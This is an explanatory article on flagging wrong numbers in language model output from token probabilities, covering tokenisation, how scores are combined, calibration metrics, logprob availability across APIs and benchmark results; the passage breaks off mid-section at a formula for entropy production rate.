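# Detecting wrong numbers in language model output from token probabilities when the domain changes

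## What does it mean to flag a wrong number from token probabilities?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, often including numbers such as a dose in a discharge letter or a revenue figure in the summary of an annual report. Some of these numbers are wrong but look no different from correct ones. As it writes, the model computes a probability for each token, or piece of text, that it produces. A detector uses these probabilities to flag numbers that a person should check before anyone relies on them. Much of the research on such detectors uses public sets of exam-style questions, but detectors are needed most in places like hospitals and finance departments, where a wrong number does harm.

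### Tokens and log-probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, express the probability of an output y₁, …, yₙ after an input x as a product with one factor per token:

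P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a token probability, the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, given everything before it. A product of hundreds of such factors is too small to work with easily, so software reports the natural logarithm of each factor, called the log-probability, and adds these instead of multiplying. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower probabilities have negative log-probabilities. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The token "Art" gets a log-probability of −0.028 (97.23%), and "Sports" gets −4.278 (1.39%). A number such as 1,250 may take up one token or several, and if it takes up several, the result depends on how their probabilities are combined.

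A token probability measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether it is true, and that text may already contain the mistake. If a model has written that 12 × 15 = 190, then 190 is by far the most likely number to follow "so the total is", and its tokens will have probabilities near 1. Ma and colleagues likewise note that the final answer to a mathematical problem can be very likely given faulty working, while an improbable token in the working hints at the error.

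### Why people use them, and who still can

Token probabilities are appealing mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute them anyway, so a score built from them needs no further run of the model and no second model to check the first. The alternatives that Ma and colleagues tested need more computation. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true normally means processing the question and the answer again, and rerunning the model with parts of the network randomly switched off took about five extra runs before the estimate settled. Token probabilities are also simple to use. OpenAI suggests accepting classifications above a threshold and sending the rest to manual review. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* has a function that converts the log-probability to a probability and accepts the output only above a level such as 90%.

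Flagging numbers this way requires the provider to return token probabilities, and several no longer do, at least for some models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why the values had vanished and was told that the 3.X models do not return them. Anthropic says its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the request field for log-probabilities. For OpenAI's models, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote the error returned when log-probabilities are requested from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They still got values from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 when they switched reasoning off. According to OpenAI, reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two probably return none. In *Logprobs deprecated for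 gpt-5 models?*, one team that had used log-probabilities to judge its system's answers reports losing them when it moved to GPT-5-mini. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines still has full access.

### How a number can be wrong

Sometimes the model invents the number. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Fin-RATE*, a test built on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A model failed to find a company's current assets and current liabilities in the balance sheet, made up values for the ratio between them, and so reported the opposite of the true year-on-year change.

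A model can also have the right figure in its input and write a different one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the example of Philippine GDP growth for 2024 appearing as 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. It also cites an experiment in which a model that received a deliberately altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. In other cases, the model gives the right numbers with the wrong labels. One model in the *Fin-RATE* test recalled two percentages correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years.

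An arithmetic error is a wrong result from the right inputs and the right formula. A unit error keeps the digits but attaches the wrong unit to them. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of clinical calculations, gives the example of a laboratory value of 134 µmol/L entered into a formula as 134 mg/dL. For creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge kidney function, 134 µmol/L is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the entered value is nearly ninety times too high. A model can also choose the wrong formula and so answer the wrong question, even if it calculates correctly. In the study's example, the model uses the Cockcroft–Gault equation for a patient with acute kidney injury when it should have used CKD-EPI, another estimate of kidney function.

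Wrong numbers often come from mistakes other than arithmetic. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test on financial documents, attributes only five errors in 100 to arithmetic and the largest share to misreading the document. When Wang and colleagues gave 940 clinical calculations to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, their automatic grader counted 757 formula errors, 426 arithmetic errors, 301 wrongly extracted values and 204 unit errors, with more than one possible per answer. Better models make a different mix of errors. In *FinChain* (2025), a set of synthetic finance problems, Xie, Orel and colleagues inspected 200 answers from GPT-5-mini by hand. Most were right and none contained invented content, and the remaining faults were mainly in computation and the use of financial concepts. Counts are hard to compare across studies because the categories differ. For example, *FinanceReasoning* (2025)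 counts unit conversion and sign errors as calculation errors, while *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups arithmetic slips with miscopied numbers.

How well a detector works depends a good deal on the mix of errors. A model that has picked the wrong formula or the wrong line of a table may give the resulting digits token probabilities as high as it would give correct ones. No threshold on those probabilities will separate such a confident error from the right numbers around it.

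Whether a number counts as wrong depends on the rule chosen for judging it. The 6% for Philippine growth is acceptable if the rule allows rounding to the nearest whole number, but wrong if it requires one decimal place. Solatorio suggests that a provider of dosage data might insist on exact equality while a statistical agency allows rounding. The original marking scheme for the clinical calculations accepted any final answer within 5%. When Wang and colleagues tightened the tolerance and also graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

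### A detector at work on ten outputs

In this invented example, a model has written ten numbers, and each number has a score between 0 and 1 that summarises its token probabilities.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

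The base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any flagging, is 30%. A detector here consists of the score and a threshold, and it flags every output that scores below the threshold. Some detectors are trained classifiers instead, but they do the same job. A false alarm is a flag on a right number, and a miss is a wrong number that isn't flagged. With the threshold at 0.90, the detector flags only H, I and J. At 0.95 it also flags F and G, which are false alarms. At 0.84 it flags only J and misses H and I. At 0.50 it flags nothing, though someone might choose that threshold if they took a score above one half to mean "probably right".

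The lower the base rate of wrong numbers, the more false alarms a reviewer has to check for each real error. The threshold of 0.95 flags two of the seven right numbers. If the same rates held for 1,000 outputs of which only 10 were wrong, the detector would catch all 10 and raise about 283 false alarms, so a reviewer would check about 29 flagged numbers for each real error.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank outputs, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seven right outputs and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the right output scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. If H had scored 0.995, above all seven right outputs, only 14 of the 21 pairs would be in the correct order, and this one confident error would lower the AUROC to 0.67. Any threshold high enough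 to flag H would then flag every other output too.

Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups outputs with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. In the table, the seven outputs above 0.90 have an average score of 0.96 and are all right, a gap of 0.04. The three between 0.80 and 0.90 average 0.85 and are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.283. The score ranks the outputs perfectly but is badly calibrated, so someone who read scores around 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right would accept all three wrong numbers.

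ECE depends on how the outputs are grouped. With all ten outputs in one group, the average score is 0.927 and the share right is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.227 even though the scores are unchanged. The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the mean squared difference between each score and its outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. For the table it is 0.218. No single measure is enough to judge a detector. One that gave every output 0.70 would have a slightly better Brier score, 0.21, and an ECE of zero, although it could not tell right numbers from wrong ones.

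A score can rank well and still be poorly calibrated because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes a proposition that a strictly increasing map, which changes the scores but not their order, leaves AUROC unchanged. The paper's experiments use confidence that models state in words, but the proposition holds for any score. Replacing 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82 in the table with 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 keeps the AUROC at 1 and lowers the ECE to 0.043. Finding a map that improves calibration on real outputs requires labelled examples.

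Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration in real data either. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a score based on perplexity, which averages log-probabilities over the tokens, ranked answers better than the probability of the whole sequence (AUROC 0.710 against 0.676) but was much worse calibrated (ECE 0.739 against 0.524).

### Where the labelled answers are

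Every calculation on the ten outputs used the bottom row of the table. On public benchmarks, that row takes almost no work to fill in. Ma and colleagues used three collections of mathematical word problems, with more than two thousand test questions in total, and a program can check the model's answer to each question against a stored one.

Clinical and financial labels cost far more. Wang and colleagues took an existing benchmark of 1,048 physician-curated cases, had a board-certified clinician re-audit every doubtful one, and removed 108. To check their automatic grader, they paid two medical experts $40 an hour to annotate answers to 46 questions. The experts agreed with each other on whether the formula was correct only 84.8% of the time. For *Fin-RATE*, Jiang and colleagues had people confirm 7,500 question-and-answer pairs one by one and recalculate the numerical values. These efforts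 produced fixed test sets, so a hospital that wanted labels for its own system's output would have to pay for similar work on its own records, and probably again after each change of model.

So developers tend to tune a detector on a source domain, where labels are easy to get, and users then apply it to a target domain, where labels are scarce. Ma and colleagues cite financial forecasting and medical decision support as reasons for wanting trustworthy confidence, but they measure it on word problems. Changing domains can make a detector less reliable even when the scores keep the same ranking. If unfamiliar vocabulary lowered all ten scores in the table by 0.05, the AUROC would still be 1, but the threshold of 0.90 would flag F and G, which are correct, as well as the real errors. Without labels, users couldn't tell which flags were false.

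## How is the probability of a whole number computed?

A detector that flags numbers needs one score per number, so its builder must decide which tokens belong to the number and how to combine their probabilities. These choices affect which numbers the detector flags.

### How models divide numbers into tokens

A tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, splits numbers by a fixed rule that differs between model families. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, while OpenAI's latest open-weight models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, reports that this model groups digits in threes from the left, with any remainder at the end. It therefore writes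 1250 as two tokens, "125" and "0", whereas Qwen uses four.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had to infer how Anthropic's Claude splits numbers into tokens. Desyatirikov lengthened a number one digit at a time and used Anthropic's token-counting service to count the tokens at each length. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, which fits groups of three digits starting from the left.

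The grouping of digits also affects how accurately a model does arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes a test in which commas placed every three digits from the right forced the tokeniser to group the digits the same way. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 97.8% with the commas and 75.6% without them. So a change of format alone can alter the error rate, and probably the token probabilities too.

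### Four ways to combine the tokens

Suppose a model writes a number as n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Four simple rules turn these into one score:

- product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
- arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- minimum: the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the exact string of tokens. This product shrinks as numbers get longer. At 0.98 per token, a three-token number has a probability of 0.94 and a ten-token number 0.82, so a threshold of 0.85 would flag every such ten-digit account number. The geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length and gives 0.98 in both cases. It equals the exponential of the average log-probability, and perplexity is its reciprocal.

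In this invented example, a model writes the dose "12.5" as four tokens, 1, 2, point and 5, with probabilities 0.98, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.98. At the third position, most of the remaining 0.30 goes to the digit 5, which would have made the number 125. The table's second column shows the same distribution over numbers with a tokeniser that groups digits. "12" and "125" are now single tokens, so the uncertainty between them appears at the first position. The last column shows a different number, 1250, in which every digit is slightly uncertain.

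| | 12.5 as 1, 2, point, 5 | 12.5 as 12, point, 5 | 1250 as 1, 2, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.98, 0.98, 0.70, 0.98 | 0.67, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

In 12.5, the model is uncertain only about the decimal point, but the alternative is a tenfold error. Both means hide this uncertainty because they average the decimal point with three high-probability digits. They give 12.5 about the same score as 1250, where no single token stands out. Only the minimum separates the two numbers. Averaging over a whole sentence hides the uncertainty even more. If the sentence has 39 other tokens, each at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.98, so a detector has to pick out the number's tokens first.

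The first two columns show why scores from different models are hard to compare. The possible numbers have the same probabilities in both columns, and the product is the same, but the geometric mean drops from 0.90 to 0.87 because there are fewer high-probability tokens to average. A threshold of 0.90 would accept the first version and flag the second. Real models also assign different probabilities to the same numbers, so even a threshold on the product may not work for another model.

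### Where the number ends, and how else the model could have written it

The probability of a whole number includes the probability that it ends after its last digit, because another digit would change its value. Suppose a model that writes one digit per token produces "50 mg", giving each digit a probability of 0.97. After the 0, it gives 0.75 to a space and 0.25 to another 0. The product over the digits, 0.94, is the probability that the number starts with 50, which includes the chance of 500. Multiplying by the 0.75 for the space gives 0.71, the probability that the number is exactly 50.

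In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked models to choose a whole number from 0 to 30. For models that write numbers one digit at a time, they computed the probability of a two-digit number by multiplying the probability of the first digit by that of the second given the first. They counted a 2 as the answer 2 only if the next token ended the output, because otherwise the probability of 2 would have included that of numbers such as 20. In running text, a number can end with a space, a unit or a full stop, so a detector would have to add up the probabilities of all these endings.

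The same value can also be written in several ways. Suppose the correct dose is half a gram, which a model can write as 0.5 g, 0.50 g or 500 mg. If these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.35, the value has a probability of 0.90. But if the model writes 0.5 g, a detector that uses only the probability of that form gets 0.40. It may then flag a correct dose because the probability is split among formats.

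The probability of a single word can be computed by adding the probabilities of its spellings. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) adds those of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. This sum leaves out other grammatical ways to continue the sentence, a limitation noted in the paper. Numbers are harder because their spellings diverge early. The list of alternatives at the first token may contain a 5, but it does not show whether the model would have gone on to write "500 mg", "500 µg" or "5 g". Finding out requires running the model again from that 5. It takes less computation to prescribe one format in advance, such as milligrams with no trailing zeros, so that each value has only one likely spelling.

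### Which digit is in doubt

Token probabilities don't reflect place value. In 7,250, a wrong first digit can change the number by thousands, but a wrong last digit changes it by at most nine. Suppose the first digit has a 5% chance of being 1 instead, and the last digit a 30% chance. The minimum rule gives the number a probability of 0.70, which is that of the last digit. But the expected error, the size of each possible error multiplied by its probability, is 0.05 × 6,000 = 300 for the first digit and 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 for the last. A reviewer who tolerates differences of up to 5% would care only about the first digit. This calculation requires the probabilities of the alternative digits and assumes they are calibrated.

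Standard training does little to make near misses more probable than other errors. It rewards probability on the correct token and treats all wrong tokens alike, so if the right digit is 3, it penalizes a 7 as much as a 4. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, review two training methods that add a penalty for numerical distance, one of which also weights digits by their place. They leave distance out of their own method, partly because digits also serve as symbols in dates, addresses and serial numbers. When they mapped one model's internal representations of the digits, 0 was close to 8 and further from 1. The second most probable digit may therefore be numerically far from the one the model writes.

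Tokenisation also makes a number's size harder to read. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that single-digit tokens carry no explicit cue to magnitude, so a model has to infer it from position. Grouping digits from the left doesn't solve this, because the token "725" stands for 725 if the number stops there and for 7,250 if a 0 follows. A tenfold error can therefore depend on the token after the last digit, which a detector that reads only the digits would miss.

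### Biased digit probabilities

A language model may give some digits more probability than the evidence in the prompt supports. Under Benford's law, which many real collections of numbers follow, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They built seven sets of arithmetic and algebra problems, with more than 1,000 questions each, whose correct answers use every digit equally often, so an unbiased model would write each digit about 10% of the time. Mistral-7B often wrote 1 more than 12% of the time and wrote 8 and 9 too rarely, and all the open-weight models tested wrote too many small digits.

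The skew was stronger where the models went wrong. For each wrong answer, Shao and colleagues recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer, and in Mistral-7B's answers these digits followed Benford's law closely. They also found that when the digits 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely at an intermediate layer, 1 gained probability fastest in the final layers. This suggests that a 1 could get a higher probability than an 8, whether both are right or both are wrong. The study did not measure this directly, because it counted digits rather than comparing their probabilities with how often they were right.

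To test whether the bias causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1 in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of answers, depending on the model and task, but it also made other answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The bias probably causes only a small share of errors. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text produced the bias.

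Lovering and colleagues found a different distortion when they gave models texts that imply a probability, such as one in which someone picks a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red. Red should get 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The errors were large across twelve models. On the marble problems and similar word problems, randomly drawn probabilities were closer to the right split than any model's.

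Most of the error came from the models putting too much probability on one option. The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant made this worse. After it, the models' entropy, which measures how widely they spread probability over the options, was only about half of what the texts implied. Irrelevant details also mattered. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first in the prompt, and the size of the error was related to how common the two numbers are in ordinary text.

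Lovering and colleagues compared token probabilities with the odds stated in a text, but a detector needs a different kind of calibration, in which token probabilities match the share of numbers that are right. A model can fail the first test and still do well on the second. Even so, a token probability of 99.7% doesn't prove that the text supports one option that strongly. If a table contains two figures that fit a sentence almost equally well, a chat model might copy the wrong one and still give it a high probability. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

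### The first wrong token

A wrong statement usually spans several tokens, and some of them signal the error more strongly than others. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used a collection of model answers in which annotators had marked every false passage. They recomputed the token probabilities for three Llama 2 chat models and a Mistral model, and tested how well measures based on them separated false tokens from true ones. For the first token of a false passage, entropy over the possible next tokens gave an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, every measure was only slightly above 0.5, the AUROC expected from random guessing.

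The later tokens fit the mistake already in the text, like the repeated 190 in the earlier multiplication example. A typical passage in the collection had six to eight tokens, so an average over the passage mixes one informative token with several that provide almost no information. The first token isn't reliable either, since its signal varied widely between answers. The passages were false statements of all kinds, so the figures may differ for numbers.

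A detector that used only the first token of each number would still miss some errors. In the 12.5 example, the first token scores 0.98 and the low probability comes two tokens later, so it shows up only in the minimum over all the tokens. In other cases, the error starts before the number. If a model writes "the dose was increased to 50 mg" when the doctor had reduced it, the low probability may fall on "increased" while the 50 scores highly, and then no rule for combining the probabilities of the number's tokens would reveal the error.

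### What the interfaces return

The product, the two means and the minimum require only the probability of each token the model wrote. Most of the refinements also require the probabilities of alternative tokens. For example, if an interface returns only the probability of the decimal point, 0.70, we can't tell whether the other 0.30 went to the digit 5, which would be a tenfold error, or to a decimal comma, which would be a harmless difference in style. Entropy, expected error and sums over spellings also depend on the alternatives.

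A short list of alternatives solves part of the problem. If the list contains the five most likely tokens, each missing token is at most as likely as the fifth, but the missing tokens can still have a large combined probability. Montero-Porras and colleagues used lists of five, and when the valid answers on the lists added up to less than 0.90, they excluded the case from analyses that needed the full distribution. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI hides the true probability of any output token that ranked below the top 20. If so, the least likely digits, which are among the most suspicious, would have no usable probability.

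Access to log-probabilities depends on the model and changes often, so the table gives the date of the evidence for OpenAI's and Google's models. Its GPT-6 entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as it stood on 25 November 2026. According to that version, users can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Token probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
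| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | apparently, with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | yes, with reasoning off | Montero-Porras and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.X | no | reply on Google's forum, by August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | user report on the same forum, by August 2026 |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* adds that the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error. Log-probabilities may be unavailable even where the documentation says they are supported. In tests up to March 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still failed with GPT-5.4 mini. In January 2026, a developer reported in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the log-probabilities came back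 empty when the model had to follow a fixed output format. Such a format is also the easiest way to stop a number from having several spellings, so a developer may have to choose between a fixed format and log-probabilities.

Users have lost access to log-probabilities on Google models they were already using. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began rejecting requests for log-probabilities that had worked until that day. A second user also lost access on a 2.5 model, although J_Kvt later found 2.5 Flash working. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer programming interface has no settings for log-probabilities.

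Without token probabilities, a user can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Desyatirikov did this with Claude to look for hidden statistical marks in its word choices, collecting up to 65 answers per prompt. An advantage of counting whole answers is that the user can group equivalent numbers, such as 0.5 g and 500 mg. But this method takes far more queries and gives only a rough estimate. With 65 answers, an estimate of a true probability of 0.70 would typically be off by about 0.06, and another answer with a 2% chance would not appear about a quarter of the time.

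Switching reasoning off to get the probabilities may also cause the model to make more mistakes, or different ones, because it answers without working through the problem first. A detector tuned in one mode would need a new test before use in the other.

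## How well do these scores find wrong numbers on public benchmarks?

The most direct evidence on numbers comes from an August 2026 study by Ma and colleagues at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm. It covers five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Every test question is a word problem whose answer is a single number. The study uses 1,319 primary-school-level questions from GSM8K, 300 shorter ones from SVAMP and 400 from GSMHard, which repeats GSM8K questions with much larger numbers to make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning.

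### Six scores on arithmetic word problems

The models wrote out their working, then a marker, then the final answer. Ma and colleagues calculated the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, both for the final answer alone and for the whole response. This gave four scores per response.

A fifth score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is true. It compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

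P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

The sixth score uses Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time the model runs. Ma and colleagues kept the response fixed, ran the model over it several times and compared the resulting probabilities at each answer token. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the single runs. Suppose half the runs give the digit 4 a probability of 0.99 and half give the digit 7 a probability of 0.99. Each run has a low entropy of 0.06, but the averaged probabilities are evenly split between the two digits, with an entropy of 0.69. The disagreement is about 0.64, and subtracting it from one gives a confidence of 0.36.

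The table shows the share of wrong answers and the ECE on the two larger sets. The answer-token column uses the arithmetic mean, and the whole-response column uses the geometric mean.

| Model and test set | Share wrong | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response | ECE, P(True) | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
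| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.219 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.742 | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
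| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

Llama-3.1-8B answered 35.0% of the GSMHard questions correctly. Its answer-token score had an ECE of 0.622, which implies that the score averaged about 0.97, when a calibrated score would have averaged 0.35. Scoring the whole response gave a lower but still large ECE of 0.320. DeepSeek-R1-8B's error rates are probably too high, because it learned to put its answers in a different format and the marking program may have missed some of them.

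Scores from the whole response were usually better calibrated than scores from the answer tokens alone. The arithmetic mean over all tokens had a lower ECE than either answer-token score in all 15 combinations of model and test set, and the geometric mean did in 13. On GSMHard, the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean for every model. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because occasional improbable steps in the working lower the geometric mean more.

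A low ECE can also be a coincidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic mean over the whole response had an ECE of 0.457 on GSMHard, so the score averaged about 0.81. On GSM8K, where the model got 82.4% right, the ECE was only 0.053. A score that stayed near 0.8 on both sets would produce both results, even if it were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues report no AUROC, but their Brier scores give some indication of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A detector that gave every GSM8K answer from Llama-3.1-8B a confidence of 0.824, the model's accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.145. The arithmetic mean of token probabilities over the whole response did slightly better, at 0.131, so it must contain some information about which answers are right. Confidence from the answer tokens did worse than the constant, at 0.167. In a plot of the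 running average of token probabilities, the curves for right and wrong responses start together, because many responses open with the same phrases, and separate as the working proceeds.

### Why the final number scores close to 1

For both Qwen3 models, the ECE of the answer tokens almost equals the error rate, as happens when every answer scores close to 1. All the answers then fall into the same group, and the ECE is the gap between their average score and the share that are right. Since the average score is close to 1, that gap is about the share of wrong answers. Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 4.2%, 19.0% and 2.8% of the answers wrong on GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP, and its ECEs were 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028. These ECEs barely changed when Ma and colleagues used 30 groups instead of 10, so practically all the answers, right or wrong, scored above about 0.97.

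The scores are so high because the model has already written the final number in its working, like the repeated 190 in the earlier multiplication example. After the marker, it only has to copy that number, so the answer-token score mostly measures its confidence in the copying. Any uncertainty about the result itself appears earlier, when the model chooses the operation or first writes the digits. Similarly, if a letter mentions a dose twice, the second mention would probably score highly even if the first was a guess.

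Saturation like this harms ranking as well as calibration. Ma and colleagues refitted the answer-token score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on labelled GSM8K examples, which removed most of the expected calibration error (ECE). But the refitted score had a Brier score of 0.059, no better than the 0.058 from assigning every answer the same probability.

When a model answers without any working, the first token of the answer can be informative. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on short factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. From the 100 most likely tokens at the first word of the answer, rescaled to add up to 1, they computed

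first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on PopQA, a set of questions that these models mostly got wrong, and 0.764 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Sampling ten more answers and grouping them by meaning gave 0.839 and 0.748 at about eleven times the generation cost. Typical questions ask for a name or a place, so the result may not carry over to numbers. Gabriel and Wang also warn that the score will not reliably catch a falsehood that the model gives with high confidence.

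Letting a model reason before it answers improves accuracy but makes the final answer's probabilities less useful for ranking. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured this trade-off by comparing pairs of models that differed only in reasoning training, and models with and without a prompt to think step by step. It scored only the final answer. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. The gain in accuracy statistically explained the gain in calibration. Scores saturated near 1 would produce this pattern, because their ECE is the error rate, which falls as the model improves.

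### Extra runs of the model

P(True) reduced the Llama models' overconfidence. On GSMHard it cut the ECE from 0.622 to 0.333 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.725 to 0.251 for Llama-3.2-3B. It made almost no difference for DeepSeek-R1-8B (0.637 to 0.634) or Qwen3-4B-Instruct (0.298 to 0.285), which were almost as confident in their wrong answers when prompted to check them.

Ma and colleagues also tried a version that added the True-or-False question directly after the response, so that the model did not have to process everything again. This cut the extra tokens by 88% on average and matched or improved on the ordinary version's ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE fell from 0.097 to 0.030 on GSM8K but rose from 0.333 to 0.465 on GSMHard.

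Dropout had the lowest ECE of the six scores on GSMHard for every model. However, Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose the dropout rate, the share of the network to switch off, separately for each model and test set. They did not tune the other scores this way. The rate matters a great deal. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the ECE on those examples from 0.159 to 0.510. Dropout also requires control over the network, so it works only with models that users run on their own machines.

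Dropout's low ECE on GSMHard is weak evidence that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For four of the five models, its Brier score was worse than if every answer had been given a confidence equal to the model's accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, for example, dropout's ECE was only 0.078, but its Brier score was 0.196, compared with 0.191 for the constant confidence. Dropout probably improved calibration largely by lowering the confidence of all the answers.

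### Ranking with entropy

Entropy is a natural next step from the probability of the chosen token, because it also takes the alternatives into account. A token with a probability of 0.5 might have one strong rival or dozens of weak ones, and the entropy differs between the two cases. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average the entropy over all T tokens of an answer. They call this average the entropy production rate, or EPR:

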